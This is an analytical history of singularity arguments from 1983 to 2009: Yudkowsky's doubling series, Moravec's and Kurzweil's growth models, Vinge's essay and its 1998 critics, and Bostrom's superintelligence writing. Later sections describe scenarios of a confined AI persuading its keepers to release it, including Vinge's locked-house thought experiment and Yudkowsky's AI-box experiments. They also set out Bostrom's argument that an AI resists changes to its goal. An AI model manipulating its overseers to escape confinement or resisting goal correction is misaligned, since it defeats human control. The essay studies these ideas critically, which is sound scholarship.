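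Most of the growth comes at the very end. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and 34 hours remain. The next doubling takes 17 of them. After twenty doublings, the machines are about a million times as fast as at the start, and two minutes remain.

The series adds up to four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the steps shrink more slowly (2, 1½, 1⅛ years) and the total is eight years. If the work doubles each time, it cancels the gain in speed, and computer speed keeps doubling every two years. If the work grows faster still, progress slows down even though the researchers keep speeding up. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital.

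The series also requires that computers have no maximum speed. This assumption is certainly false, but if physics allowed only a millionfold gain, the doublings would stop after the twentieth, and the machines would still do a million years of thinking every year.

Delays in making chips are a more serious problem, because faster thinking does not shorten all of them. Suppose that factories need three months to produce each generation, however quickly the machines design it. The first four steps then take 2¼, 1¼, ¾ and ½ years, and no later step takes less than three months, so the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs. Speed would eventually rise about sixteenfold each year, which is enormous but only exponential. In Ord's 2026 analysis, this minimum time for one round of the loop is the deciding factor.

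In November 1996 Yudkowsky posted a few lines of the argument to the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technology enthusiasts. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that it would take a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years. According to a reply posted the same evening, computer power does not have to equal smartness, because the scenario starts with computers that already have roughly human intelligence, and from then on speed is enough. This answers the first objection, but only by assuming the hardest part. The second objection concerns the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work, which the series itself does not justify.

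Another subscriber, Leitl (1996), denied that computer power was doubling steadily. He thought it had already reached "the saturation zone" and that memory was hardly getting faster. Computers became vastly more powerful in the following decades, so he was wrong about saturation. He was right, though, that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, so a computer's speed depends on what it is doing.

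Two years later, in a message titled *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave up the series as a forecast and explained that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He said it did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still held the conclusion, and thought the series too pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence itself. Given hardware equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. These claims relied on his confidence in himself and in experts in other fields, which is much weaker support than a calculation that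 others can check.

Yudkowsky later asked, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers from 1998. He thought it would be very wrong to expect their progress to fall back to its 1998 level. Computers are evidently only one of the things that make engineers productive. But Intel's engineers think at the same speed whatever computers they use, while the engineers in the series are themselves computers, so the example is better evidence about the present than about the case he had imagined.

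### How fast the speed-up must be

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much of a speed-up the argument needs. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let "world knowledge", W, determine the speed of computers, V. He first supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. For example, a sorting method that halves the computation needed and a chip layout that doubles the computation done by the same circuits together make a computer four times as effective.

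Under these assumptions, computing speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, if a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, their speed becomes infinite at a finite date, whether or not people keep contributing.

Moravec considered the multiplying assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger store of knowledge takes more computing to search. He weakened the assumption step by step and found, to his surprise, that the singularity was hard to get rid of. It disappears if speed is merely proportional to knowledge, but returns if speed grows with the square of knowledge. The square is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the world's total computing power grows that way if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion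 to knowledge.

The same contrast appears if one counts generations of machines, as Ord does in retelling Moravec's result. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design the next. If the second, third and fourth generations are 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first, and so on, the steps take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years. These steps shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit. If the later generations are instead 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, the steps take 2, ½, 2/9 and ⅛ years, and the total never exceeds about 3.3 years. A singularity therefore requires much less than Yudkowsky's repeated doubling.

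Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the boundary more exactly. If the growth rate of a quantity x equals x raised to any power above 1, there is a singularity, though it recedes as the power approaches 1. It comes at time 1 for a power of 2, at time 10 for a power of 1.1, and at time 100 for a power of 1.01. Just above exponential growth, however, lies a narrow strip of rules with no singularity. One of them is x(1 + log x), which gives double-exponential growth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Three of these rules compare as follows, if x is 1 at time 0:

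| Growth rate of x | x at time 1 | x at time 3 | x at time 9 | When x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.7 | 20 | 8,100 | never |
| x to the power 1.1 | 2.9 | 35 | 10 billion | at time 10 |
| x(1 + log x) | 5.6 | 190 million | a number of over 3,500 digits | never |

For nearly the whole period, the curve that never becomes infinite is far above the curve that does. People living through such growth would have little reason to care which kind of curve it followed.

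Hal Finney, who had recently presented similar equations himself, objected to Moravec's. A mailing-list message titled *Re: Hans Moravec* quotes him as doubting that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The message adds that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Moravec's results allow for some diminishing returns but not for arbitrarily strong ones, and he had no data on how strong they are. Sandberg found that economists usually chose equations that rule out explosive growth because they considered it unrealistic, so their models could not have settled whether Moravec was right.

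### Kurzweil's curves

Ray Kurzweil brought the argument to a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "law of accelerating returns" takes the idea that technology speeds up its own progress and extends it to all evolution, including that of organisms. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he concluded that technology had advanced at least exponentially since it began, and that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially.

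Kurzweil's best evidence was the price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the second book, Kurzweil (2005) reported that the time computer power took to double had fallen from three years in the early 1900s to two around mid-century and one by the time he wrote.

To compare computers with the brain, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Hutter describes three ways to estimate this: counting neurons and their connections, scaling up from simulations of small parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. These give between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does. Simulating every connection would take about 10^19, since there are 10^11 neurons with a thousand connections each, and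 each connection handles a hundred signals a second at a thousand calculations per signal.

If computer power doubles every year, a thousandfold disagreement about how much is needed changes the predicted date by only ten years. Errors in the growth rate matter more. Kurzweil fitted a curve to data on computer power per dollar and predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and that of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, around 2049. On his curve, computer power per dollar was doubling about every 1.2 years in 2000, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it had stayed at 1.2 years, the first date would be three years later, in 2026, and the second 17 years later, in 2066.

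Kurzweil substituted total computation for intelligence, as Solomonoff had substituted the number of researchers and Yudkowsky processor speed. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he placed the singularity in the 2040s, when the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Total computation is the loosest of the three substitutes, because Solomonoff and Yudkowsky started from machines that could already do research, whereas the computing power Kurzweil described could just as well be used to forecast the weather.

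Despite the title of his book, Kurzweil rejected a mathematical singularity. He found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and thought the data fitted double-exponential growth. To explain this growth, he argued that when the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only a little, with the logarithm of its size. The total value of a network of n users is then n log n, and growth at that rate is double-exponential.

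The appeal to finite resources does not favour his curve, because double-exponential growth would also exhaust any finite world. As the table shows, it can do so long before a curve with a singularity would. Sandberg found another weakness in a version of the model where money for computing grows at a fixed exponential rate. It is unclear why new knowledge should not also increase that money, and any such increase would give the equations a finite-time singularity.

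### Objections to Kurzweil

Critics accused forecasters like Kurzweil of extending trends without considering what might change them. He replied in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that an evolutionary process accelerates because it builds on its own past achievements. This explains why progress might speed up, but not why it should follow a particular curve through 2049.

The curves for computing rest on measurements of machines, but for longer spans of history Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones, whose spacing depends on who makes the list. According to Sandberg, the forecaster Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from various sources and concluded that change was about halfway through its course and would slow down. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Another writer had projected a date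 of 2053 from five data points.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber questioned his own list of historical events in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Over 40,000 years, the intervals between the most notable events seemed to shrink exponentially, reaching zero within a few decades. He asked whether this was only a by-product of how people allot memory to the past. If people remember recent events in more detail, the events on any list will cluster near the date it was written, and a scholar in 1500 would have found history converging on the sixteenth century. One could test this by comparing lists from different centuries. The objection does not apply to the price of computing, because people recorded it at the time.

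The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to extrapolating from faster hardware to machines that think. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but expected researchers to learn the software of intelligence by studying the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he answered critics who thought software was hardly improving with the example of speech recognition. A $5,000 program in 1985 recognized a thousand words and could not follow continuous speech, and by the time he wrote, he could buy a far better one for $50. This was only one product, but Moravec (1998) had given a more general reason for optimism in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware.

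Later events fit Moravec's and Kurzweil's views on this point better than Hofstadter's, since much of the ability of very large neural networks comes from the amount of computing used to train them. Hofstadter later changed his mind, and in the interview *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* he calls the prospect of a far greater intelligence "terrifying" and says that language models reinforce the idea that human creativity comes from the brain's hardware.

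In 2006 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised a different part of Kurzweil's case, the idea that an AI would reach a singularity by repeatedly improving itself. *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, finds McDermott's arguments unconvincing. Goertzel thinks Kurzweil made a good case for one plausible route, in which people first reach human-level AI by emulating a brain. Speed helps with McDermott's difficulty on that route, at least for a while, because engineers can run an emulated brain on a faster computer without understanding how to improve its design. The first gains would therefore not depend on the machine's ability to redesign itself.

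### Speed as a substitute for intelligence

The central step of the speed argument does not require a theory of intelligence. People can judge whether a machine does the work of a good researcher by looking at the research. If it does, the same machine on hardware a thousand times faster will do a thousand years of that work in a year, apart from time spent waiting for experiments and factories. This would transform science even if the machine never had an idea that a good human researcher could not have had.

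How much a thousand years of work achieves depends on the problem. Suppose a design consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the right combination is to try them all. Each additional choice doubles the number of combinations, so a machine a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more choices in the same time. Something similar may have happened in chess. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, more than thirty years of exponential growth in computing and in the performance of algorithms produced steady gains in Elo rating. That result partly reflects the logarithmic Elo scale, a caveat that doesn't apply to the count of choices. If designing faster chips or better minds is mostly a search of this kind, each further improvement will take many times more work than the last, and faster researchers may not keep up.

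Running a mind faster also does not give it abilities it lacks. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind, which would not reach human insights however fast it ran, and Hutter later distinguished speed explosions from intelligence explosions. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by starting with machines that already matched human researchers. Their calculations do not establish when such machines would arrive, or whether a mind of human quality, given enough time, would discover everything that a better mind could.

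## Vinge's singularity and its first critics, 1983 to 1998

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought that better minds would change the world more than faster ones. He first ran into the difficulty of imagining a better mind when he tried to sell a story about a person of superhuman intelligence. The magazine editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can call a character a genius, but still has to think of the character's clever ideas.

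Vinge wrote about the singularity in an opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls the piece his "first in-print fling" at the subject. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) credits it with the first use of the word in its present technological sense. Vinge made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

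Vinge later explained that he borrowed the word "singularity" from physics, where it means a point at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it.

### Four routes and an analogy

The 1993 essay lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
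- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human intellect

Vinge drew confidence from having four routes, since one might succeed where another failed. But the first three all depend largely on better computer hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, all three would be blocked. The steady improvement of hardware was also his main reason for expecting the event between 2005 and 2030. The routes also don't obviously lead to the same kind of intelligence. A network that wakes up and a person with an improved brain might both count as superhuman yet share no superhuman ability.

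Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought them much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing human intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test. If so, people with computers had reached the top of the only available measure of intelligence without much changing in the world. The tests would then have been no use for identifying superhuman intelligence, because anything more intelligent than a person with a workstation would have got the same score.

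Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would speed up progress, as human thought had done before it. Natural selection can test a design only by letting real animals live or die with it. Mammals that move into a cold region may need thousands of generations to evolve thicker fur, while a person can imagine a coat and sew one within a week. Vinge estimated that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if's" in their heads. He argued that machines that ran them much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals.

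In the first step of this comparison, human thought introduced a new method by replacing real trials with imagined ones. In the second, a machine that runs the same kind of imagined trials faster only speeds up that method. The essay's main argument about the consequences of superhuman intelligence is therefore about speed, which Vinge considered the less important half of the matter. Imagined trials are also only as good as the knowledge behind them. Nobody could have discovered penicillin by thinking, however fast, without first learning what the mould does to bacteria.

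Vinge offered even less support for the step from human to superhuman intelligence. He wrote that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He quoted Good's argument for this claim but did not supply its missing premises.

### Competition and confinement

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

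The argument is convincing for advances that benefit whoever makes them, but weaker for a step that everyone believes will ruin whoever takes it, since there is no advantage in being the first to lose control. Rivals may disagree about which step that is, and each may hope to stop just short of it. In 1998 Vinge imagined two states with military programmes, both convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win for good, taking ever greater risks in the final hours. He thought this might cause a real extinction. He did not consider whether rivals that frightened might agree to let inspectors into their laboratories. Since he had not ruled that out, he had not shown that the event was inevitable.

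The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and using only their results. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with limited access to outside information, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. You would have a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed for them. Over some years of your time, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

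The masters could avoid this by running the machine slowly, asking it only narrow questions, or building rules of conduct into its mind. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly inferior to an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. The same argument applies to the other precautions. His case against confinement therefore depends on his claim about competition, and an agreement that limited competition would weaken both.

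### Signs that it was not coming

Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen and, unlike most forecasters, described what people would see if it didn't. There would be no singularity if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right in their arguments against thinking machines. Inadequate hardware might also prevent it. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the human brain's computing power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

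Even the largest of these gaps would, by itself, only have delayed a singularity, by about 66 years if hardware doubled in power every two years. But Vinge expected that in such a world hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". Progress would end, though people would probably look back on the period as a golden age.

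By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to the effectiveness of software. He conceded that he had not defined the effectiveness of software quantitatively, a defect his law shared with many claims about intelligence.

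Vinge suggested watching how engineers built their largest systems. If they went on specifying every step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. The change took somewhat longer, but engineers now train the most capable AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour step by step. By Vinge's test, this is evidence for the singularity, though it shows only that engineers got past one obstacle.

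### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge came closer than any earlier writer on the subject to asking what greater intelligence would consist of. He called a mind that is like a human one but faster, such as the prisoner in the locked house, *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* would be "more than cranking up the clock speed". He doubted, for example, that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of life. He added that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

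The example suggests a test that Vinge did not spell out. One mind is stronger than another, and not merely faster, if it can solve everything the other can and also some problems that the other could not solve in any amount of time. At best, this test ranks minds without measuring how far apart they are. It may not even rank every pair, because each mind might solve a problem that the other never could.

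The example shows that the scale has at least two steps, with humans above dogs, but it also leaves open whether anything could be above humans in the same way. The difference between weak and strong superhumanity appeared "profound" to Vinge, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like. He still believed that thinking about the strong kind would produce the best guesses about the world after the singularity, and he complained that most speculation assumed the weak kind. His preference is understandable, since the strong kind would be more novel, but people can say something definite only about the weak kind.

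Near the end of the essay, Vinge named some likely features of strongly superhuman beings. They could communicate at very different rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could also copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. These features describe how such a mind is organised, and they would make it very strange. But committees can also split, merge and change size, and few people regard them as superhuman. Vinge did not explain why these features would make a mind better at solving problems.

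### Describing the unknowable

Vinge wrote that the singularity is a point where people must discard their models and "a new reality rules". In a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly that Elon University reproduces, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable", though his essay describes them at some length.

Vinge considered human extinction possible, but perhaps not the scariest outcome. He imagined minds of human ability working as components of larger ones. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, but with a one-sided dedication to their work that would put them in a mental hospital today. At the other extreme, he imagined a willing slave with a thousand times a person's capabilities in every way, which could grant that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. That figure assumes the wishes amount to one person's work, and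 a wish to end ageing would probably take more. In the kindest version, people become the superhuman beings and live as long as the universe allows. Their minds would have to keep growing, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop".

Vinge could call the future unknowable and list things that might happen in it without contradicting himself, but he also made predictions. He stated flatly that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also urged people to set the initial conditions well, because a small push can start an avalanche. That advice makes sense only if we can foresee, at least roughly, what different initial conditions would lead to.

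Vinge said that he had "only analogies" for what would happen after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. The implications of this analogy vary with the animal. People exterminated the dodo, keep chickens in cages, pay for surgery on cats and ignore most bacteria. All of these are less intelligent than people, so the gap in intelligence does not settle how the stronger party behaves. That depends on what the stronger party wants and what it needs from the weaker one. The analogy can therefore suggest possible outcomes, including all of Vinge's, but it does not show which are likely.

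The comparison with rabbits also leaves out that people would design the first superhuman machine, or become it, while rabbits had no part in designing human beings. This gives people some chance of influencing the machine's goals, although Vinge was right that having this chance doesn't mean they would know how to use it.

Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. This may be true of beings that merge and divide at will, but we can still object to human extinction without a new ethics.

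### The critics of 1998

Five years after Vinge's essay, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to stay on any one point for long. Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not contribute. The thirteen people who did included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Vinge answered each of them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) brought eight of the comments to a wider audience.

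These critics mostly accepted that machines would equal people, but they attacked Vinge's claim that nobody could understand what would come next. He was used to a different objection, that machines would never equal people.

Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim. It would mean that we know little about the world after the singularity and cannot find out more, so nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well. He thought we could predict a good deal from the values of the people who built the first superintelligence, since it could shape the world to the values they gave it. This method is reasonable if the builders succeed in giving it their values. Bostrom treated failure to do so as a serious mistake that they might avoid, but he did not say how.

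Nielsen observed that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but informed people could give it a high probability. Some limits also apply to any mind, however intelligent. If relativity is right, a superintelligence cannot send signals faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that certain problems cannot be solved efficiently. Vinge accepted that some clear goals would remain unattainable. These limits rule out some futures, but both extinction and paradise remain possible.

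Hal Finney took up the comparison of people with insects in posts exchanged on the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He argued that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around people. We might likewise foresee a few simple facts about superhuman beings without following their thoughts. But insects evolved these habits over a very long history with large animals. Dodos had no such history with people and did not run away. We would have no history with the first superhuman minds either, so our position would be closer to the dodo's.

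Hanson denied that minds fall on a single scale, with each one incomprehensible to those below it. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand us because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people have language, can reason generally, and can describe many kinds of mind more capable than their own. Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, compared the gap between people and superhuman beings to the gap between computers with less and more memory, arguing that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation step by step.

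However, a person can carry out the steps without understanding them. Suppose a chess program examines a hundred million positions before each move. Someone who worked through them by hand, one per second without sleep, would need more than three years per move, and would play superbly without knowing why the moves were good. A great many thoughts could therefore be beyond us in practice, even if none is in principle.

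Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a person, while the rest of its mind supplied it with extraordinarily good intuition. Sullivan thought large companies already worked much like this. Nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a chief executive of ordinary intelligence can decide to build one. In that sense, he suggested, the singularity had already happened.

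Vinge was prepared to defend only two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for some years more, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The second claim is far more modest than "completely unknowable" and, unlike that phrase, does not conflict with his own descriptions. It also gives little reason to expect a catastrophe or a golden age, because people already live with many things they do not understand.

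### Does intelligence drive progress?

Hanson also criticized the claim that more intelligent beings would produce still more intelligent ones, faster and faster. He thought people pictured an engineer who repeatedly makes himself 1% smarter and finds each step equally hard. Yudkowsky's series of doublings rests on the same assumption. In both cases, the explosion disappears if the work required for each step grows as fast as intelligence does.

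He gave several reasons to expect the work to get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. These cases suggest that diminishing returns are normal, but they all concern people whose brains stayed much the same, so they are weaker evidence about minds that can redesign themselves. Still, Vinge had offered no evidence that the work would stay equally easy.

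Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in thinking speed makes certain kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not make it grow faster afterwards. This is right for a speed-up in accounting, but less clearly right for one in research, which may lead to further speed-ups. Hanson's growth model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) did allow for a much faster mode of growth, roughly a century and a half away if historical trends held. A new technology might bring it sooner, but only by greatly raising the return on investment.

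Max More accepted that machines would reach the human level but doubted that they would then leap far beyond it. He noted that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make anyone much smarter. Even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A sufficiently capable machine might get around some of these delays, though probably not all of them.

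Yudkowsky gave intelligence an even larger role than Vinge did. In 1998 he expected superintelligent beings to be better than we are at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it, a view he later abandoned. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, though he could not think why anyone would build one. On this point Bostrom had the better argument, because skill at reaching a goal does not give a reason to choose a good one. Vinge felt drawn to Yudkowsky's enthusiasm but noticed that Yudkowsky presented the singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination that had helped many ideologies succeed whether or not it was true.

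The debate on the mailing list turned to timing. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) complained that Vinge expected within a few years of the first superhuman machines what most people would accept as possible within a billion years. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge's only support for this was the comparison with natural selection, which Hanson took to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed. This seemed inconsistent with history, since progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

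Finney answered that computers might still be too few and too weak to matter, and that their effect could appear suddenly once they passed some threshold. That was possible, but in 1998 nobody could say where that threshold was. Hanson replied that even if total computing power determined progress and kept growing at its current rate, the result might be a doubling every two years, perhaps still too slow for Vinge's scenario.

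Vinge joined in on 16 September and ranked the possible outcomes. He thought the most likely was a very sudden transition arising from large networks of small processors. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. He did not explain the order. Hanson gave up the same day, writing "Uncle" and concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman beings. Yudkowsky, who believed that Vinge was correct, had similarly complained a few days earlier that Vinge's statements were too abstract to debate until someone turned them into a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge.

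## The benefits and dangers listed from 1988 to 2009

Between 1988 and 2009, several writers listed the possible benefits and dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Their lists are fairly similar. Most include an end to disease, ageing and poverty as benefits, and the danger that humanity could become extinct.

Every listed benefit and danger depends on some link between intelligence and the result. A machine could rid the world of malaria only if it was intelligent enough to find a remedy, if it or its users had the power to get the remedy to everyone who needed it, and if ending malaria was among its aims. These are separate claims, since a brilliant biologist may lack the money to distribute a remedy or may prefer to work on something else. Some early writers never explained why more intelligence would bring the listed results. Critics make this complaint about the early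 writers in general, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for at least part of what they claimed.

### Successors, abundance and self-copying machines

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec predicted that machines would become as complex as people within a century and then go far beyond them. He thought of these machines as our descendants, so it did not much trouble him that they would replace us, as children usually replace their parents. For people who did not want to be left behind, he imagined a robot surgeon that reads a brain layer by layer and moves the mind into a computer, where spare copies can be kept in case of accidents.

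Children get genes and an upbringing from their parents, so parents can count on some resemblance. Machines get only what their builders manage to put in, so when Moravec called them "children" he assumed that they would share some of our aims, which he needed to show. Survival by copying raises a different problem, because the surgeon, however intelligent, cannot settle by its skill whether the mind in the computer is the patient or a very good copy of a patient who has died.

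Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has the most generous list of benefits. It predicts that tiny robots in the bloodstream would repair cells and reverse ageing, and that machines that assemble goods atom by atom would make almost anything from cheap materials. Kurzweil mostly extended trends, as he had done for computer chips, to argue that intelligence would solve these problems. But testing whether a treatment adds thirty healthy years to people's lives takes a long time, no matter how fast its designers think.

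Kurzweil admitted that no purely technical defence would work against a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence would find a way around any defence a lesser one devised. He relied on open markets to give machines widely shared human values, since customers would have to accept each step. Customers can reject a product they see fail, but this is a weaker safeguard against faults that appear only after everyone has bought the product.

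Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar expectations. In his *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a device that copies itself every hour becomes more than 16 million devices in a day. Joy wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

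Joy's main fear was that small groups of ordinary people would soon be able to design a new plague. This danger hardly depends on machine intelligence, so his warning could be entirely correct even if no machine ever designed a better machine. Someone has to be clever enough to design the plague, but the disease itself can kill without any intelligence, as smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people.

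### Bostrom on problems and paperclips

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined his terms more carefully. As in 1998, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than any human brain at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it isn't integrated enough to be one intellect. For example, you cannot have a conversation with it.

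Defining a superintelligence as wise and socially skilled makes part of the argument too easy, because it follows from the definition that the machine will give good advice and be persuasive. The harder question is whether an intelligence explosion would produce such a machine. A series of machines, each better than the last at designing machines, might end with one that is superb at engineering but has no wisdom and very poor social skills.

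Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology people can already foresee. His examples include weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, self-copying space probes, an end to ageing and disease, the transfer of minds to computers, and the revival of people frozen after death. He thought a superintelligence could solve, or at least help solve, problems such as disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering, and he found it hard to think of any problem it could not help with.

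His reason was that a superintelligence would do research far better than people. This supports the claim that greater intelligence would solve problems when what is missing is knowledge. But people have had a measles vaccine since 1963, and children still die of measles because nobody has vaccinated them. A superintelligence might help with that too, by making vaccines cheaper or planning their delivery better, but this work is different from discovery, and somebody would have to let the superintelligence do it.

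Bostrom's main claim about intelligence and aims was that they are not linked. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of serving humanity or of making as many paperclips as possible. In 1998 he could not think why anyone would build a machine with a pointless goal, but in 2003 he suggested that a well-meaning team might do so by mistake. A machine with the paperclip goal would then turn the earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. The builders of a superintelligence might also make it serve only themselves, or ask it for a world that looks attractive but turns out to lack something essential.

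Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever goal it started with. Someone who wants to remain your friend will not take a pill that would make him want to hurt you. In the same way, a machine with goal X would not change its goal to Y, because the change would make X less likely to be achieved. The argument applies as much to a goal of making paperclips as to a goal of friendship, which is why he considered the choice of the first goal so important. He restricted the argument to machines with a definite top goal and noted that people may not have one. Engineers now train the leading AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing a goal into them, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to those systems.

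Bostrom gave less support for the link from intelligence to power. He thought it "plausible to suppose" that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, because it would plan better than anyone and invent new technologies. Even on an isolated computer, it might persuade its keepers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person, through typed messages, to let him out. Yudkowsky succeeded both times in 2002 but did not publish the conversations. The result shows that even a human can sometimes be persuasive enough, though two unpublished conversations are weak evidence.

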